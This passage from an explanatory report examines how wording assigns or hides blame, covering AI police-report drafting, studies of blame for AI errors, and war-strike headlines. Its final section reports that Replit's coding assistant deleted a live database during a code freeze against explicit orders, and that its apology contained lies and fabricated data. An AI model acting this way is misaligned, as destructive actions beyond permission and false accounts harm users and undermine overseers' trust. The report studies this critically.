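GPT-4o's lower rate of agentless passives suggests that it names the agent more often than people do, but its higher rate of nominalizations might suggest the opposite. Suppose, for illustration, that people write 10 agentless passives and 20 nominalizations per 1,000 words. GPT-4o would then write about 5 and 42. If roughly a quarter of the 22 extra nominalizations left out the agent, they would offset the 5 missing passives. Reinhart and colleagues didn't measure how many nominalizations left out the agent.

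Many nominalizations have no agent to leave out. "Robustness," for example, describes a quality rather than an action. Others have an agent and still name it. Biber's method also finds nominalizations by endings such as *-tion* and *-ment*, so it wouldn't count the "shooting" in "officer-involved shooting."

Participial clauses usually take their subject from the main clause, so the sentence still names the agent. But that agent can be a bullet rather than the person who fired it, as in "The bullet went through a wall, killing a girl."

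Reinhart and colleagues also mention earlier research that found fewer human grammatical subjects in ChatGPT's writing than in people's. That finding is more relevant to who gets named, although a human subject isn't always the one who acted.

The models' preferences seem to come largely from *instruction tuning*, the later training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. Meta released its Llama 3 models both with and without this training, and the untuned "base" versions used most features at rates closer to people's. Larger models were no more humanlike than smaller ones. All six models date from 2024, and companies change their tuning with each new release, so these rates could be quite wrong for 2026 models.

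The task also differs from writing a report because the models were continuing a text and could invent what happened next. A model that drafts a police report has a source text, and the relevant test is whether it keeps the agents that the source names.

### Are most AI summaries agentless?

Startari (2026), in *Suffering Without Perpetrators*, argues that AI-written accounts of wars can describe civilians' suffering in detail while leaving out who caused it. For example, "X bombed a residential area" becomes "a residential area was hit." Startari has also claimed, in self-published work, that most sentences in AI summaries of legal and medical documents omit who performed the action.

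This could be true even though GPT-4o has a low rate of agentless passives. Legal and medical documents are full of sentences like "The motion was denied" and "The patient was given antibiotics," so a summary could be mostly agentless and still name more people than the original did. A percentage for the AI summaries means little without the same percentage for the source documents or for human-written summaries of them. The genres also differ, since Reinhart and colleagues' main collection included neither court filings nor medical records.

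The result would also depend heavily on which sentences count as agentless. "The patient has a fever" names no agent because there is none. If such sentences were included, the count could easily exceed half without showing that a model had left anyone out.

*Suffering Without Perpetrators* proposes some reasonable measures, including an "agent deletion rate," and acknowledges that the passive voice can be accurate when nobody knows who acted. But its introduction cites only Startari's own earlier papers to support the theory, and its abstract ends with a conclusion about plagiarism that seems to belong to a different article. The claim about legal and medical summaries is worth testing, but it isn't a reason to set aside Reinhart and colleagues' much better documented results.

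### From recording to signed report

Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many of the body cameras US police wear, launched the report-drafting tool Draft One in April 2024. Hundreds of police departments now use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Axon's engineers describe how it works in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

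1. The officer uploads the body-camera footage and enters details such as the type of incident and the severity of the charge. The language model doesn't use these details, so that they can't bias the draft against the suspect.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
3. A language model writes a draft from the transcript, following detailed instructions from Axon.
4. Where the transcript lacks something, the draft contains a note in brackets beginning with "INSERT." The officer has to deal with every note before going on.
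5. The officer edits the draft, signs it with his or her full name and submits it.

The fourth step is supposed to make officers read the draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that an officer can also just delete the brackets. In a Jotwell review of Ferguson's article, Mary Fan describes another check, in which the software plants a nonsense detail that the officer has to find and remove. Axon told a Colorado police department about a bug that had let officers get around these checks at least three times.

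Fortune (2024) reported that an Oklahoma City sergeant got a draft in eight seconds instead of spending 30 to 45 minutes writing. He called it completely accurate and better than anything he could have written. It included the color of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant didn't remember hearing. That detail might help an investigation, but officers who use Draft One sign a statement that the report is consistent with their own recollection.

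### What the microphone misses

Draft One uses only the audio, so it can't describe anything that happened in silence. According to EFF, a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, which tried the product, told reporters that if officers "saw something but didn't say it," the camera wouldn't know. Suppose an officer pushes a man against a car without speaking. The recording contains a thud and perhaps a shout, so the officer has to add the push to the report. The officer then chooses whether to write "I pushed him against the car" or "he was placed against the car," even though software wrote most of the surrounding text.

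The transcript can also attribute an action to the wrong person. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that when people talk over each other, the software may assign one speaker's words to another. If two brothers have been fighting and one says "I hit him first," this mistake would reverse their roles, and the report could then contain a clear, active sentence that names the wrong brother.

Fradella and White describe a similar error in a test on a past case, which Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. The draft said that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but according to the officer who reviewed the footage, she had said there were no threats. The officer caught the mistake. A tool could make this kind of error even if its sentences always named the agent.

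Axon has published a sample draft about a speeding driver. The officer is the agent almost throughout, as in "I requested the driver's license" and "I issued a verbal warning." The draft uses an agentless passive for the driver's cooperation, where the license "was provided without incident." One of the notes prompts the officer for the "method of speed determination," a nominalization that leaves out who measured the speed, so the officer could answer "radar" without saying who used it.

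The statement that the driver "acknowledged the infraction" is more worrying. The driver may have said "Yes, I was speeding," but a driver who said "Oh, okay, I didn't know that" might only have been acknowledging the officer. EFF raises the same concern about people who say "yeah" just to show they are listening. A small change in wording can turn a statement into an admission, as it did for the man in California whose interpreter turned *se me cayó* into "I dropped her."

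### What 92 supervisors noticed

In 2024, Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, led a randomized trial of Draft One that found it saved officers no time. Adams and several colleagues then took 80 reports from a randomized trial and asked 92 police supervisors from around the country, who had been approving reports for an average of 22 years, to rate them. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80 reports.

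The supervisors didn't know which reports were AI-assisted, and their guesses were no better than a coin flip. In the study's abstract, Adams and colleagues report these results from 354 ratings, about four per supervisor:

| Measure | AI-assisted reports compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | No reliable difference |
| Accuracy | Lower (*p* = .038) |
| Readability, measured by software | Lower |
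| Share that supervisors would approve | The same, about 22% |

Adams estimates that AI assistance would lower a typical report's accuracy from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. That corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.36, about two thirds the size of the effect of wording on blame for Mrs. Smith's fire.

The evidence for this drop is moderate at best. A *p* value of .038 means that a difference this large would arise about 4 percent of the time if AI assistance had no effect. But the study used six measures, and the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck could be as high as one in five. Adams and colleagues add that AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six, and calculate that this would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. That calculation treats the measures as independent, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on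 several.

The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, which is different from counting its errors against the footage. Stiff wording might lower a supervisor's rating and specific details might raise it, whether or not the report is correct.

The supervisors in the study rated AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete but were just as willing to approve them, so their doubts wouldn't have kept more of those reports out of court. The lower ratings for completeness make sense, since the tool can't see. The ACLU seems too optimistic in taking the study as a sign that experienced police managers aren't fooled by AI writing.

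Supervisors may judge reports more generously when they know about the AI. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that after an earlier trial in a single police department, supervisors thought the tool had noticeably improved the quality and completeness of reports.

The AI-assisted reports used longer words and required a higher reading level, which fits Reinhart and colleagues' finding that models use many nominalizations. A British pilot also found AI-generated witness statements harder to read than those officers wrote themselves, according to the Open University. But readability formulas mostly measure syllable counts and sentence length, so a sentence such as "The perpetrator subsequently assaulted the complainant" can score badly even though it states exactly who did what.

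### When a false detail gets through

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which 432 people received an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information made participants' memories less accurate and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

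Having people actively look for errors and showing them the body-camera footage both largely worked as safeguards, but they may not help with wording. Footage can show a reader that a claim is false, but "the man fell during the arrest" may be consistent with a video of an officer tripping him. In the Super Bowl experiment, people who had just watched the video were still influenced by whether they read that Timberlake "tore" the costume or that the costume "tore." Nobody has yet tried the same test with a police report and body-camera footage.

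### Axon's count of "very active" words

Axon has published its own evaluation, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. Twenty-four outside experts in fields such as law enforcement and criminal law rated 59 reports that officers wrote alone and 59 that they wrote with Draft One, without knowing which were which. On a 1-to-5 scale, the AI-assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 versus 3.97) and coherence (4.05 versus 3.75). They scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

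These results don't contradict the study of 92 supervisors, because Axon's experts didn't rate accuracy. A fluent report with a serious mistake could have scored well on everything they did rate. According to the summary, Draft One's calibration keeps its reports "factual and reliable," but the study didn't test that.

Axon drew the two groups of reports from different incidents of similar types, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the cases or the officers. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the same ratings as a comparison of 113 "pairs" of reports, which readers could take to mean that each pair described one incident.

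One of Axon's measures comes close to the subject of blame. The company counted how many of the words describing suspects were "very active," such as "run," as opposed to "active" words like "walk" or "passive" ones like "sit." Reports by officers alone scored 1.9, and AI-assisted reports scored 0.76. Axon says the less active wording may better protect suspects' presumption of innocence.

An officer who writes "lunged" about someone who stepped forward makes the person sound dangerous, and a model working from the transcript might not. But if the person did lunge, leaving it out makes the report less accurate. AI drafts may also mention running and lunging less often because these movements are often silent and the tool works only from audio.

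The measure also doesn't track grammatical voice. It counts "sit" as passive, although "the suspect sat down" is an active sentence with a clear agent. Axon applied it only to suspects, so it would miss a report that described a suspect gently but said "force was used" without mentioning which officer used it. In earlier tests, Axon (2024) also counted omissions and incriminating words, and found no significant difference by race. A tool could still pass those tests if it left out officers' actions equally often for every race.

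None of these evaluations measured how often the reports omit the agent. A researcher would have to compare each report with the recording to measure this. The researcher would also have to compare them with reports that officers wrote alone, because police were writing sentences like "the suspect was taken into custody" long before they had AI.

### The disappearing first draft

Even someone with a large collection of finished reports would struggle to tell which sentences the model wrote. In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One didn't save its drafts. An officer could paste the text into the department's records system, and the original disappeared when the window closed.

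Axon did this deliberately. One of its product managers said at a roundtable that the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the drafts to the unsaved versions of a report an officer types in a word processor. EFF replies that a word processor doesn't supply the sentences. With Draft One, Axon's software writes one version and an officer writes another, and a defense lawyer might reasonably want to see both.

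Suppose a report says "the man was injured during the arrest," but on the recording the officer says "I broke his arm." If the first draft read "I stated that I had broken his arm," the officer must have removed the admission. If the draft already had the vaguer sentence, the officer may have just missed the problem. Nobody can tell which of these failures occurred without seeing the draft.

The audit logs that EFF examined recorded when an officer requested a draft or signed the acknowledgment, but not the text of either version. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't produce a list of their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required officers to mention Draft One in the text, which made the reports searchable.

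### What a vendor might want left out

The instructions that Axon gives its model are also hidden. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast about the technology, Adams argues that the public and officers should be able to see these instructions. Changing one line could alter the wording of reports in hundreds of departments, and of news stories that copy those reports. An instruction to "sound objective" might encourage impersonal sentences, while "always say who did what" would probably discourage them.

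In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the ACLU in August, Stanley (2026) points out that the companies also have an interest in what goes into the reports. Axon sells Tasers, drones and license plate readers, which can all come up in a police report. The company could tell its model to leave them out or make them look good.

In a partial precedent, Vigilant Solutions, which made license plate readers, once advised police in a training slideshow to leave its equipment out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells its own AI report-writing tool. A company in that position could change the software instead of having to persuade each officer.

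Stanley presents this as a possibility and doubts that any company is doing it yet. The article includes no response from Axon, and Axon's own evaluation didn't cover how reports describe its products.

If a vendor did interfere with the wording, it might emphasize the officer's role rather than hide it. "The Taser failed to stop him" makes Axon's product the agent of a failure, while "the officer missed him with the Taser" blames the officer, so Axon would presumably prefer the second sentence. Some reports might name officers as agents more often and others might mention equipment less, so measuring only the overall rate of agent omission could miss the bias.

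### Disclosure laws in Utah and California

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose when they use AI to draft a report. EFF described the Utah measure as a bill in July 2025, but Kiowa County Press reports that the requirement was already in place when California became the second state to adopt one. California's governor signed SB 524 on October 10, 2025. The law also requires police departments to keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI.

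Adams thinks disclosure alone changes little, because commercial vendors were already adding a notice to their reports. The vendors may have been doing so, but EFF found departments that didn't use the notice. A legal requirement would at least let departments find their own AI-assisted reports, though readers still wouldn't know which sentences the officer wrote.

Keeping the drafts would do much more. Before the California bill passed, EFF described it as requiring departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. Draft One, as EFF described it in 2025, couldn't meet that requirement. Axon may have changed the product for its California customers since then, though Stanley was still citing EFF's findings in August 2026 and didn't mention any change.

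Some prosecutors have gone further than either state. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narratives written with AI assistance. This avoids the problem in King County, but nobody there will learn how AI-assisted reports compare with ordinary ones. A department that kept the recording, the first draft and the signed report could find out whether reports left officers out of the events they took part in, and whether the model or the officer had removed them.

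## A medical chatbot's error described in two ways

A report about an AI system's mistake can hide the people involved by making the system the agent, as in "The chatbot gave bad advice." This is *AI-as-agent wording*. *AI-as-instrument wording* presents the system as something people built or used, as in "The company gave bad advice through its chatbot." An experiment published in May 2025 appeared to show that AI-as-agent wording leads readers to hold the company less responsible, but the evidence is weak, and some of the reported statistics contradict that conclusion. If the effect is real, it would matter in court, because a chatbot can't pay damages.

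### Dr. A.I. and the common cold

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, wrote a five-sentence story about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. and its maker, Health A.I. The chatbot recommends a dangerous home cure for a common cold. Several people who follow the advice end up in the hospital, one person dies, and the families prepare to sue the company. The two versions differ in these phrases:

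| AI-as-agent version | AI-as-instrument version |
|---|---|
| The chatbot "captured widespread attention after being released by a tech company" | The company "captured widespread attention after they created" the chatbot |
| Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" accurate advice | Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" accurate advice |
| "based on what it knew about users' symptoms" | "based on the company's data about users' symptoms" |
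| "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure" | "a recommendation for a dangerous home cure" was "generated by Dr A.I." |

Students at the University of South Carolina each read one version and rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. They also rated their own experience with AI and retold the story from memory. The analysis included 122 of the students.

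Petersen and Almor expected the wording to have more effect on people who knew little about AI, since they would have no understanding of their own to compare with the story's portrayal. They report that AI-as-agent wording led students with little AI experience, but not the others, to assign more responsibility to the AI. They also report that it led all students to assign less responsibility to the company, especially the more experienced ones. They conclude that such wording is dangerous because even experienced people may fail to hold companies accountable.

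### Nearly identical averages

The average ratings show almost no difference between the versions.

| Party | AI-as-agent version (57 readers) | AI-as-instrument version (65 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The gap in the AI's rating corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.02, compared with 0.53 for blame in the original restaurant fire experiment. The company's average was slightly higher under AI-as-agent wording, the opposite of the claimed effect.

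Petersen and Almor caution that these averages aren't very informative, because the ratings of the AI clustered at 0, 50 and 100. That clustering is a good reason to use a different kind of regression, as they did. But the medians, which are less sensitive to extreme ratings, also hardly differ between the groups. The AI's median was 50 in both groups, and the company's was 72 with AI-as-agent wording and 71 with the other wording.

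The sample was also small. Judging from the spread of the ratings, the true effect of AI-as-agent wording on the company's average rating could be from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 11. The study would probably have detected an overall effect as large as the one in the restaurant fire story, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

The claimed result therefore depends on regression models with an *interaction*, which lets the effect of the wording vary with the reader's experience. This is legitimate in principle, because a wording could raise ratings among inexperienced readers and lower them among experienced ones, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

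### The wrong sign

For the effect of wording on the company's responsibility, Petersen and Almor report *z* = −2.01 and *p* = 0.036. These numbers don't quite match, since a *z* of −2.01 gives a *p* of about 0.044, and a *p* of 0.036 would need a *z* of about −2.10. This may be just a typing error, and both *p* values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even so, the result is weak evidence, because the study tested several effects on three different ratings.

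The signs of the effects are a bigger problem, because their meaning depends on which version of the wording is coded as 1 and which as 0. In the model of the company's responsibility, the effect of wording is negative and its interaction with experience is positive.

- If the AI-as-agent version is 1, that wording lowered the company's rating, but the drop became smaller as experience increased. Petersen and Almor report that it became larger.
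- If the AI-as-instrument version is 1, AI-as-agent wording raised the company's rating among less experienced students and lowered it, if at all, among more experienced ones. Petersen and Almor report that it lowered the rating for everyone.

At least one of Petersen and Almor's two statements about the company must therefore be wrong, unless the reported signs are wrong. Their results for the AI's responsibility make sense only if the AI-as-instrument version is coded as 1. If they used the same coding for the company, most of these students, who had little AI experience, may have held the company *more* responsible after reading that the chatbot "made an error," which would also fit the slightly higher average. They have posted their data online, so rerunning the model could settle the question.

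### What a larger study should change

Even a clear difference in how readers judged the two versions wouldn't have shown that grammar caused it, because the versions also differed in content. Readers learn from "made an error" that something went wrong inside the system, while the other version never calls the advice an error. "What it knew" attributes knowledge to the chatbot, and "the company's data" adds that the company held the data. The two accounts of the restaurant fire were much more closely matched.

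The grammatical contrast is also weak in the sentence where it matters most, because "generated by Dr A.I." is passive but still names the chatbot as the agent. In the experiment on police killings, a passive that named the officer had no significant effect on blame.

Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students and excluded 35 who didn't finish or couldn't recall the key details. Some of those excluded showed no sign of realizing that the story involved an AI. If one version made this easier to miss, excluding them could have made the two groups less comparable. They kept students who only mixed up the similar names of the chatbot and the company, "Dr. A.I." and "Health A.I.," so some of these students may have rated the wrong one.

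The researchers had no target sample size based on an expected effect. They argue that 122 people were enough because the effect size barely changed as the last fifteen were added. But an estimate usually changes little when each new person adds less than 1 percent to the data, and a stable estimate can still be wrong.

A better study would give the company and the chatbot clearly different names. It would change one feature at a time, either the grammar or words such as "knew" and "error." It would also ask about AI experience before the story, since reading about a fatal chatbot might change how experienced people feel they are. Half of these students rated their experience at 10 or below, so the new sample should include people who use AI at work every day. A simple comparison would need about 800 people for a good chance of detecting a small effect (a *d* of 0.2), and detecting an interaction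 could take several times as many.

### Radon, robots and background reading

The Dr. A.I. experiment built on studies in which the agent was an object or a substance. Petersen and Almor cite Dragojevic, Bell and McGlone (2014), who found that people held radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, more responsible when a health message made it the agent. Similar wording made educational materials about a flu virus more persuasive. Wording that makes an AI the agent could plausibly work the same way, but no company makes radon, so the radon study can't show whether blaming a product leads people to excuse its maker.

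The evidence on robots is mixed. Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022) found that factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike after reading that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than after reading that "UR-5" is in idle mode. A year later, they didn't find this effect among technology students. Petersen and Almor suggest that experience with robots might explain the difference, but so might the changes in method between the two studies.

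Petersen's doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), reports further experiments in which wording that presents an AI as the agent could increase its perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. This makes the claim about the AI more credible. The more worrying claim was about companies, and the dissertation's abstract doesn't mention any effect on them.

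A much larger experiment found that human-like language had little effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 718 US adults read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version called recommendation systems "smart engines" that "make predictions", while the other described them as sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

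When Hou and colleagues analyzed both technologies together, the evidence favored no effect on the responsibility of the developer, the user or the AI. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on the developer's responsibility and was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

These results count against the idea that a general habit of describing AI in human terms quickly changes whom people blame. They are weaker evidence about the wording of an accident report, because the human-like language was in the background reading, not in the descriptions of the harms. The rankings may also be hard to change. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which made them more negative about its effect on society but didn't clearly change their rankings, so a few human-like verbs probably wouldn't change them either.

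### Dividing blame between people and machines

Who made the harmful decision seems to affect blame much more than grammar does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and US about an AI system that makes money by hacking bank accounts. In some versions the user ordered the hacking, and in others the system chose it. In another experiment, the AI system gave the instruction and a person carried it out. Participants rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

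| Who decided to hack the accounts | Person's blame | AI system's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who told the AI system to do it | 87 | 47 |
| The AI system, after the user asked it to make money | 50 | 74 |
| The AI system, which also set the goal of getting money | 49 | 73 |
| A person, after the AI system told them to make money | 94 | 25 |

People blamed the AI system more when it chose the crime, but they blamed a person even more for making the same choice. Ratings of causality followed a similar pattern.

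Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had either ignored a warning from safety tests or failed to run them. Ratings of the user fell, especially when the AI system had chosen the crime, while ratings of the AI system hardly changed. In another experiment, they described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the system had chosen the crime, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same.

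That second result suggests that just listing more parts of a machine could help excuse its user. However, the comparison was between experiments that recruited their participants separately, and the average age was 38 in one and 45 in the other. A more reliable test would randomly assign people from a single sample to the two descriptions.

Blaming an AI system becomes a practical problem when someone has to pay for the harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault for accidental harms among the victim, the user, the company providing the AI system and the system itself. About 36 percent assigned the system some fault in at least one case. One juror who assigned it 65 percent of the fault explained that it had deleted important business data "without checking with anyone first."

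The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript divided it very differently from one another.

| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
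| One juror, afterward | 10% | 55% | 35% | — |
| Another juror, afterward | 12% | 47% | 41% | — |
| A third juror, afterward | 25% | 30% | 45% | — |

The juror in the second row gave the AI system's whole share to the company. The next one increased everyone's share in proportion. The last one reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's, which in many states would reduce the victim's compensation.

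Jurors moved at least part of the AI system's share to the victim or user in 73 percent of the 97 divisions in which they had blamed it. Many of these jurors were scaling up their earlier answers, and only 27 percent shifted fault away from the company by more than that scaling would. Some of the 27 percent may be noise, since people often give different numbers when they answer a question twice. Still, blaming a chatbot doesn't guarantee that its company will escape liability or that the company will pay the victim the chatbot's share.

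Using AI doesn't automatically excuse the user either. *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp et al., 2024) surveyed 1,802 people in four countries and found that British participants blamed people more for harmful content if they had produced it with a language model.

None of these studies of how people divide blame compared wording that presents the AI as an agent with wording that presents it as an instrument. A researcher could easily do so by giving Nguyen and colleagues' jurors the same facts in both wordings.

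### Should writers avoid human-like language for AI?

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that describing a machine as the one acting often obscures people's interests and goals. They recommend replacing "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT," and "hallucination" with "undesirable output," since software doesn't perceive anything. They offer "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for "AI agent," partly because its acronym is unappealing. They admit some of their phrases are clunky and longer than the usual ones, but think it may be good for people to stop and consider what the technology does.

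The evidence that such language misleads readers is weak. Hou and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Inie, Bender and two others found that, overall, human-like descriptions didn't affect people's trust in AI systems. But Bender and Inie also argue that such descriptions are inaccurate, which can be true even if they don't change what readers think.

The best reply is that describing the AI as the agent is sometimes the shortest accurate way to say what happened. For example, a user might ask an AI system to make money without knowing it would hack bank accounts. "The user hacked bank accounts with AI" accuses the user of a crime they didn't choose. "The AI system hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money" is brief and makes clear who decided what. If the user had ordered the hacking, the first sentence would be fair and the second would be misleading.

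Making a machine the agent in a sentence also doesn't have to imply that it has a mind, any more than "the ladder broke the window" does. "Dr. A.I. recommended a dangerous cure" describes an output, while "Dr. A.I. tried to help" suggests an intention, and a writer can use the first kind of sentence without the second. The first kind can still leave people out of the account, but "Health A.I.'s chatbot recommended a dangerous cure" solves much of that problem by naming the company.

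### "Betrayed by AI"

In November 2026, Newsweek published an article by O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The headline makes AI the agent and uses a verb that suggests disloyalty. But according to the article, President Trump ordered the attack, and former officials say the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, says leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. "Leaders overestimated what AI could do for the war" would be closer to this account.

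The article also covers the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, which it says killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings when O'Connor wrote, so there was no official confirmation of the software's exact role or who was at fault.

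Other headlines about the school strike had different agents. In March, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, named the US military as the agent, which "Fired Missile at Elementary School in Iran." In an Associated Press story by Frankel (2026), *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, the agent was the missile. Both headlines fit the reported facts, though readers of Frankel's have to infer that somebody fired the missile.

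IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is harder to defend. Its own summary lists three reported causes from an unreleased Pentagon review: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. People decided to cut the staff and rely on the software, but the headline names only the AI as a cause.

Even the more careful accounts leave out an important person. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the basic problem to a military intelligence record that "had not been adequately updated" after the site changed. The agentless passive omits who was responsible for updating the record. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, a reporter may have no reliable way to name that person, and making AI the agent would make the omission harder to notice.

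## AI assistants' accounts of their own errors

When an AI assistant makes a mistake, it often gives the first account of it. The assistant can state plainly who acted, as in "I deleted the data," and still mislead people about what happened or who should fix it. In July 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's database and then wrote a long confession. Part of the confession was false, and the passages reported in the press blamed only the assistant.

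### "A catastrophic failure on my part"

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit's coding assistant. The assistant is an AI agent that writes and runs software from requests in ordinary English. Fortune (2025) reported that the assistant deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze," when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

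Lemkin posted the assistant's messages on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded there. The press quoted these phrases:

| Writer | Words | Who is the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | "I destroyed months of work in seconds" | The assistant |
| Lemkin | "it ignores all orders and deletes your database" | The assistant |
| Masad | "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" | The assistant |
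| Masad | "Unacceptable and should never be possible" | Nobody |
| Masad | "we started rolling out automatic DB dev/prod separation" | The company |

All three described the deletion as something the assistant did, and Masad attributed to the company only what it did afterward. That isn't necessarily evasive. Masad promised to automate "dev/prod separation", which means keeping the database that programmers experiment on apart from the live one, and so more or less conceded that it hadn't been automatic. But readers had to infer this, and Masad could have told them directly by writing "We built an assistant that could delete a customer's live data."

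The name "Replit" can mean the company, its platform or the assistant. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that "Replit went rogue." Lemkin presumably meant the assistant, but a reader could reasonably blame the company.

The confession also answered a leading question. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the assistant to confirm that it had "deleted our entire database without permission" during the freeze. The question already included the agent, the act and the lack of permission, so the assistant only had to agree. The California officer's "Where did you throw her?" was leading in the same way, although Lemkin's accusation was true. At Lemkin's prompting, the assistant also rated its own behavior 95 out of 100 on a catastrophe scale. The day before the deletion came to light, it had written an apology email at Lemkin's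 request, and Lemkin said the email contained lies or half-truths.

An AI system also wrote one of the public records of the incident, the summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents. The summary is labeled "AI generated." It presents the assistant as the agent that "ignored" instructions, "deleted" the database and "fabricated" data, while the company appears only in the possessive "Replit's." It also gives the assistant a motive, "to cover up the error," which nobody had established. Elsewhere the entry refers to "permanent data loss," although Lemkin got the data back.

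### Four reports of one deletion

An assistant could report a deletion like this one in ways that direct blame toward itself, its user, its *developer* (the company that built it) or its *deployer* (the organization that put it into use).

| Report | Who or what is the agent? | Where it directs blame | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I deleted the data." | The assistant | The assistant | Who gave it access to the data |
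| "The data was deleted." | Nobody | Nowhere in particular | Who or what did it |
| "Your command deleted the data." | A command | The user | Whether the user wanted a deletion |
| "I was deployed without a safeguard." | Nobody | The deployer or the developer | Which of them, and what the assistant did |

"Your command deleted the data" works like "The ladder broke the window." A command has no intentions, so the reader looks for the person behind it, and "your" identifies that person. The wording would be fair if the user had typed an instruction to delete the database, but it would have been false in Lemkin's case, because the assistant had explicit directions to make no more changes without permission.

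"I was deployed without a safeguard" is an agentless passive, but it hardly protects the people it leaves out, because readers will tend to ask who deployed the assistant. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and kept the database there too, according to an article quoted in blogs.ua.es' *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Most of the blame for a missing safeguard would therefore go to Replit, though some people might think a customer shouldn't have tried a new tool on important data. The same sentence would leave far more doubt about whom to blame if a hospital had bought an assistant from one company and connected it to records held by another.

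An AI assistant can give more than one true account of the same error, because the accounts can concern different questions in the sequence that Malle and colleagues proposed. "I deleted the data" concerns only cause. "I was deployed without a safeguard" concerns prevention and sounds like an excuse on its own.

A more useful report might read: "I ran a command that deleted the live database, although you had told me to change nothing. Replit's platform let me do this without your approval. I haven't tried to restore the data yet." It identifies the assistant as the one that deleted the database, mentions the company's part and avoids guessing about recovery. The assistant can write the second sentence honestly only if it knows how the platform works, and should otherwise leave it to someone who does.

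### A speaker that cannot pay

If Dana tells her neighbor "I broke your window," the neighbor learns who did it and who should pay for the repair. An assistant that says "I deleted the data" uses the same grammar, but it has no money to pay compensation or a fine. Its developer can retrain it or take it off the market, which may prevent similar accidents but doesn't compensate anyone for the deleted data.

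Some people would say that the assistant isn't apologizing. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users respond to different chatbot apologies, mentions the objection that an apology requires beliefs and intentions. The study also describes a framework in which every apology has an "offender." It isn't obvious who the offender is when a chatbot apologizes. The program produced the error, but the company may have sold it knowing that such errors were likely.

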